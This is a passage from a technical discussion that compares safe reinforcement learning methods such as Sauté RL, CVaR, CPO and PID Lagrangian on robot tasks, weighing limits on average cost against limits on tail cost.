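| Sauté RL | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The experiment showcased Sauté RL, but its ranking of the other methods is more neutral and supports tail limits. The CVaR method's average cost was about a sixteenth of CPO's, and its score was only about 7% lower. Averages can be misleading, since the PID method had a lower average cost than the ordinary Lagrangian method but a higher 99th-percentile cost.

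The same table weakens the case for complicated tail methods. Sauté RL had lower costs and a higher score than the CVaR method, although the difference in score is small compared with the variation in the results. Sauté RL still failed in some episodes. At least 99% of episodes had no cost, so the average of 0.22 came from at most 1% of episodes, which must have averaged at least 22 each.

Sauté RL is less suitable when a small risk is acceptable. Suppose a fast route earns 5 more reward than a slow one but goes over budget on one trip in 1,000. If going over budget brings a total penalty of 10,000, the expected penalty is 10, which outweighs the extra reward, so the robot will take the slow route. A designer who would accept a 0.1% risk could lower the penalty, but would have to guess the right value. A probability or CVaR limit avoids this guess because the designer chooses α directly.

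### Tail limits when some cost is acceptable

The argument for limiting the tail is strongest when the limit is above zero, because the average can then meet the limit even if some episodes are very bad. In the circle task with the point robot, for example, CPO's average cost of 15.0 was well below the limit of 25, but the standard deviation was 59.2. Since costs cannot be negative, at least one test episode must have had a cost above 200, over eight times the limit. FCPO had a similar average in this task and a standard deviation of 23.2, although it does not limit the tail either.

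A designer can also protect the tail with an ordinary Lagrangian method by lowering the limit on average cost. If the average cost is μ, the worst fraction α of episodes can average at most μ/α, so keeping μ at or below αℓ guarantees a CVaR of at most ℓ. For a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 10%, the designer would set the average limit to 2.5. If no more than 10% of episodes have any cost, the two limits are equivalent, because all the cost falls in the worst 10%. In that case, a special CVaR method doesn't allow any additional policies, though it may still learn better.

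Some policies satisfy a strict tail limit without any such adjustment. In the half-cheetah task, the PID method had an average cost of 2.2 with a standard deviation of 1.9. For any distribution, the average of the worst 10% of episodes is at most three standard deviations above the mean, which is 7.9 here. The same bound is 11.8 for FCPO and 2.8 for FOCOPS, an approximation of CPO that needs less computation. All three bounds are far below 25, so a CVaR method could not have improved safety by that standard.

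Lowering the average limit works badly when every episode has some cost. In Canary's battery task, the budget was 150 and α was 2%, so the average limit would have to be 3, and a robot that uses energy with every step could hardly move. A method that measures the spread can allow an average much closer to 150 if energy use varies little between episodes.

A useful control for future experiments would therefore be to run a well-tuned Lagrangian method with several limits on average cost and compare it with a tail method at the same measured CVaR. Kim and Oh partly did this in their tests of TRC by trying several limits for the simpler methods, but the methods in their table still differ in safety.
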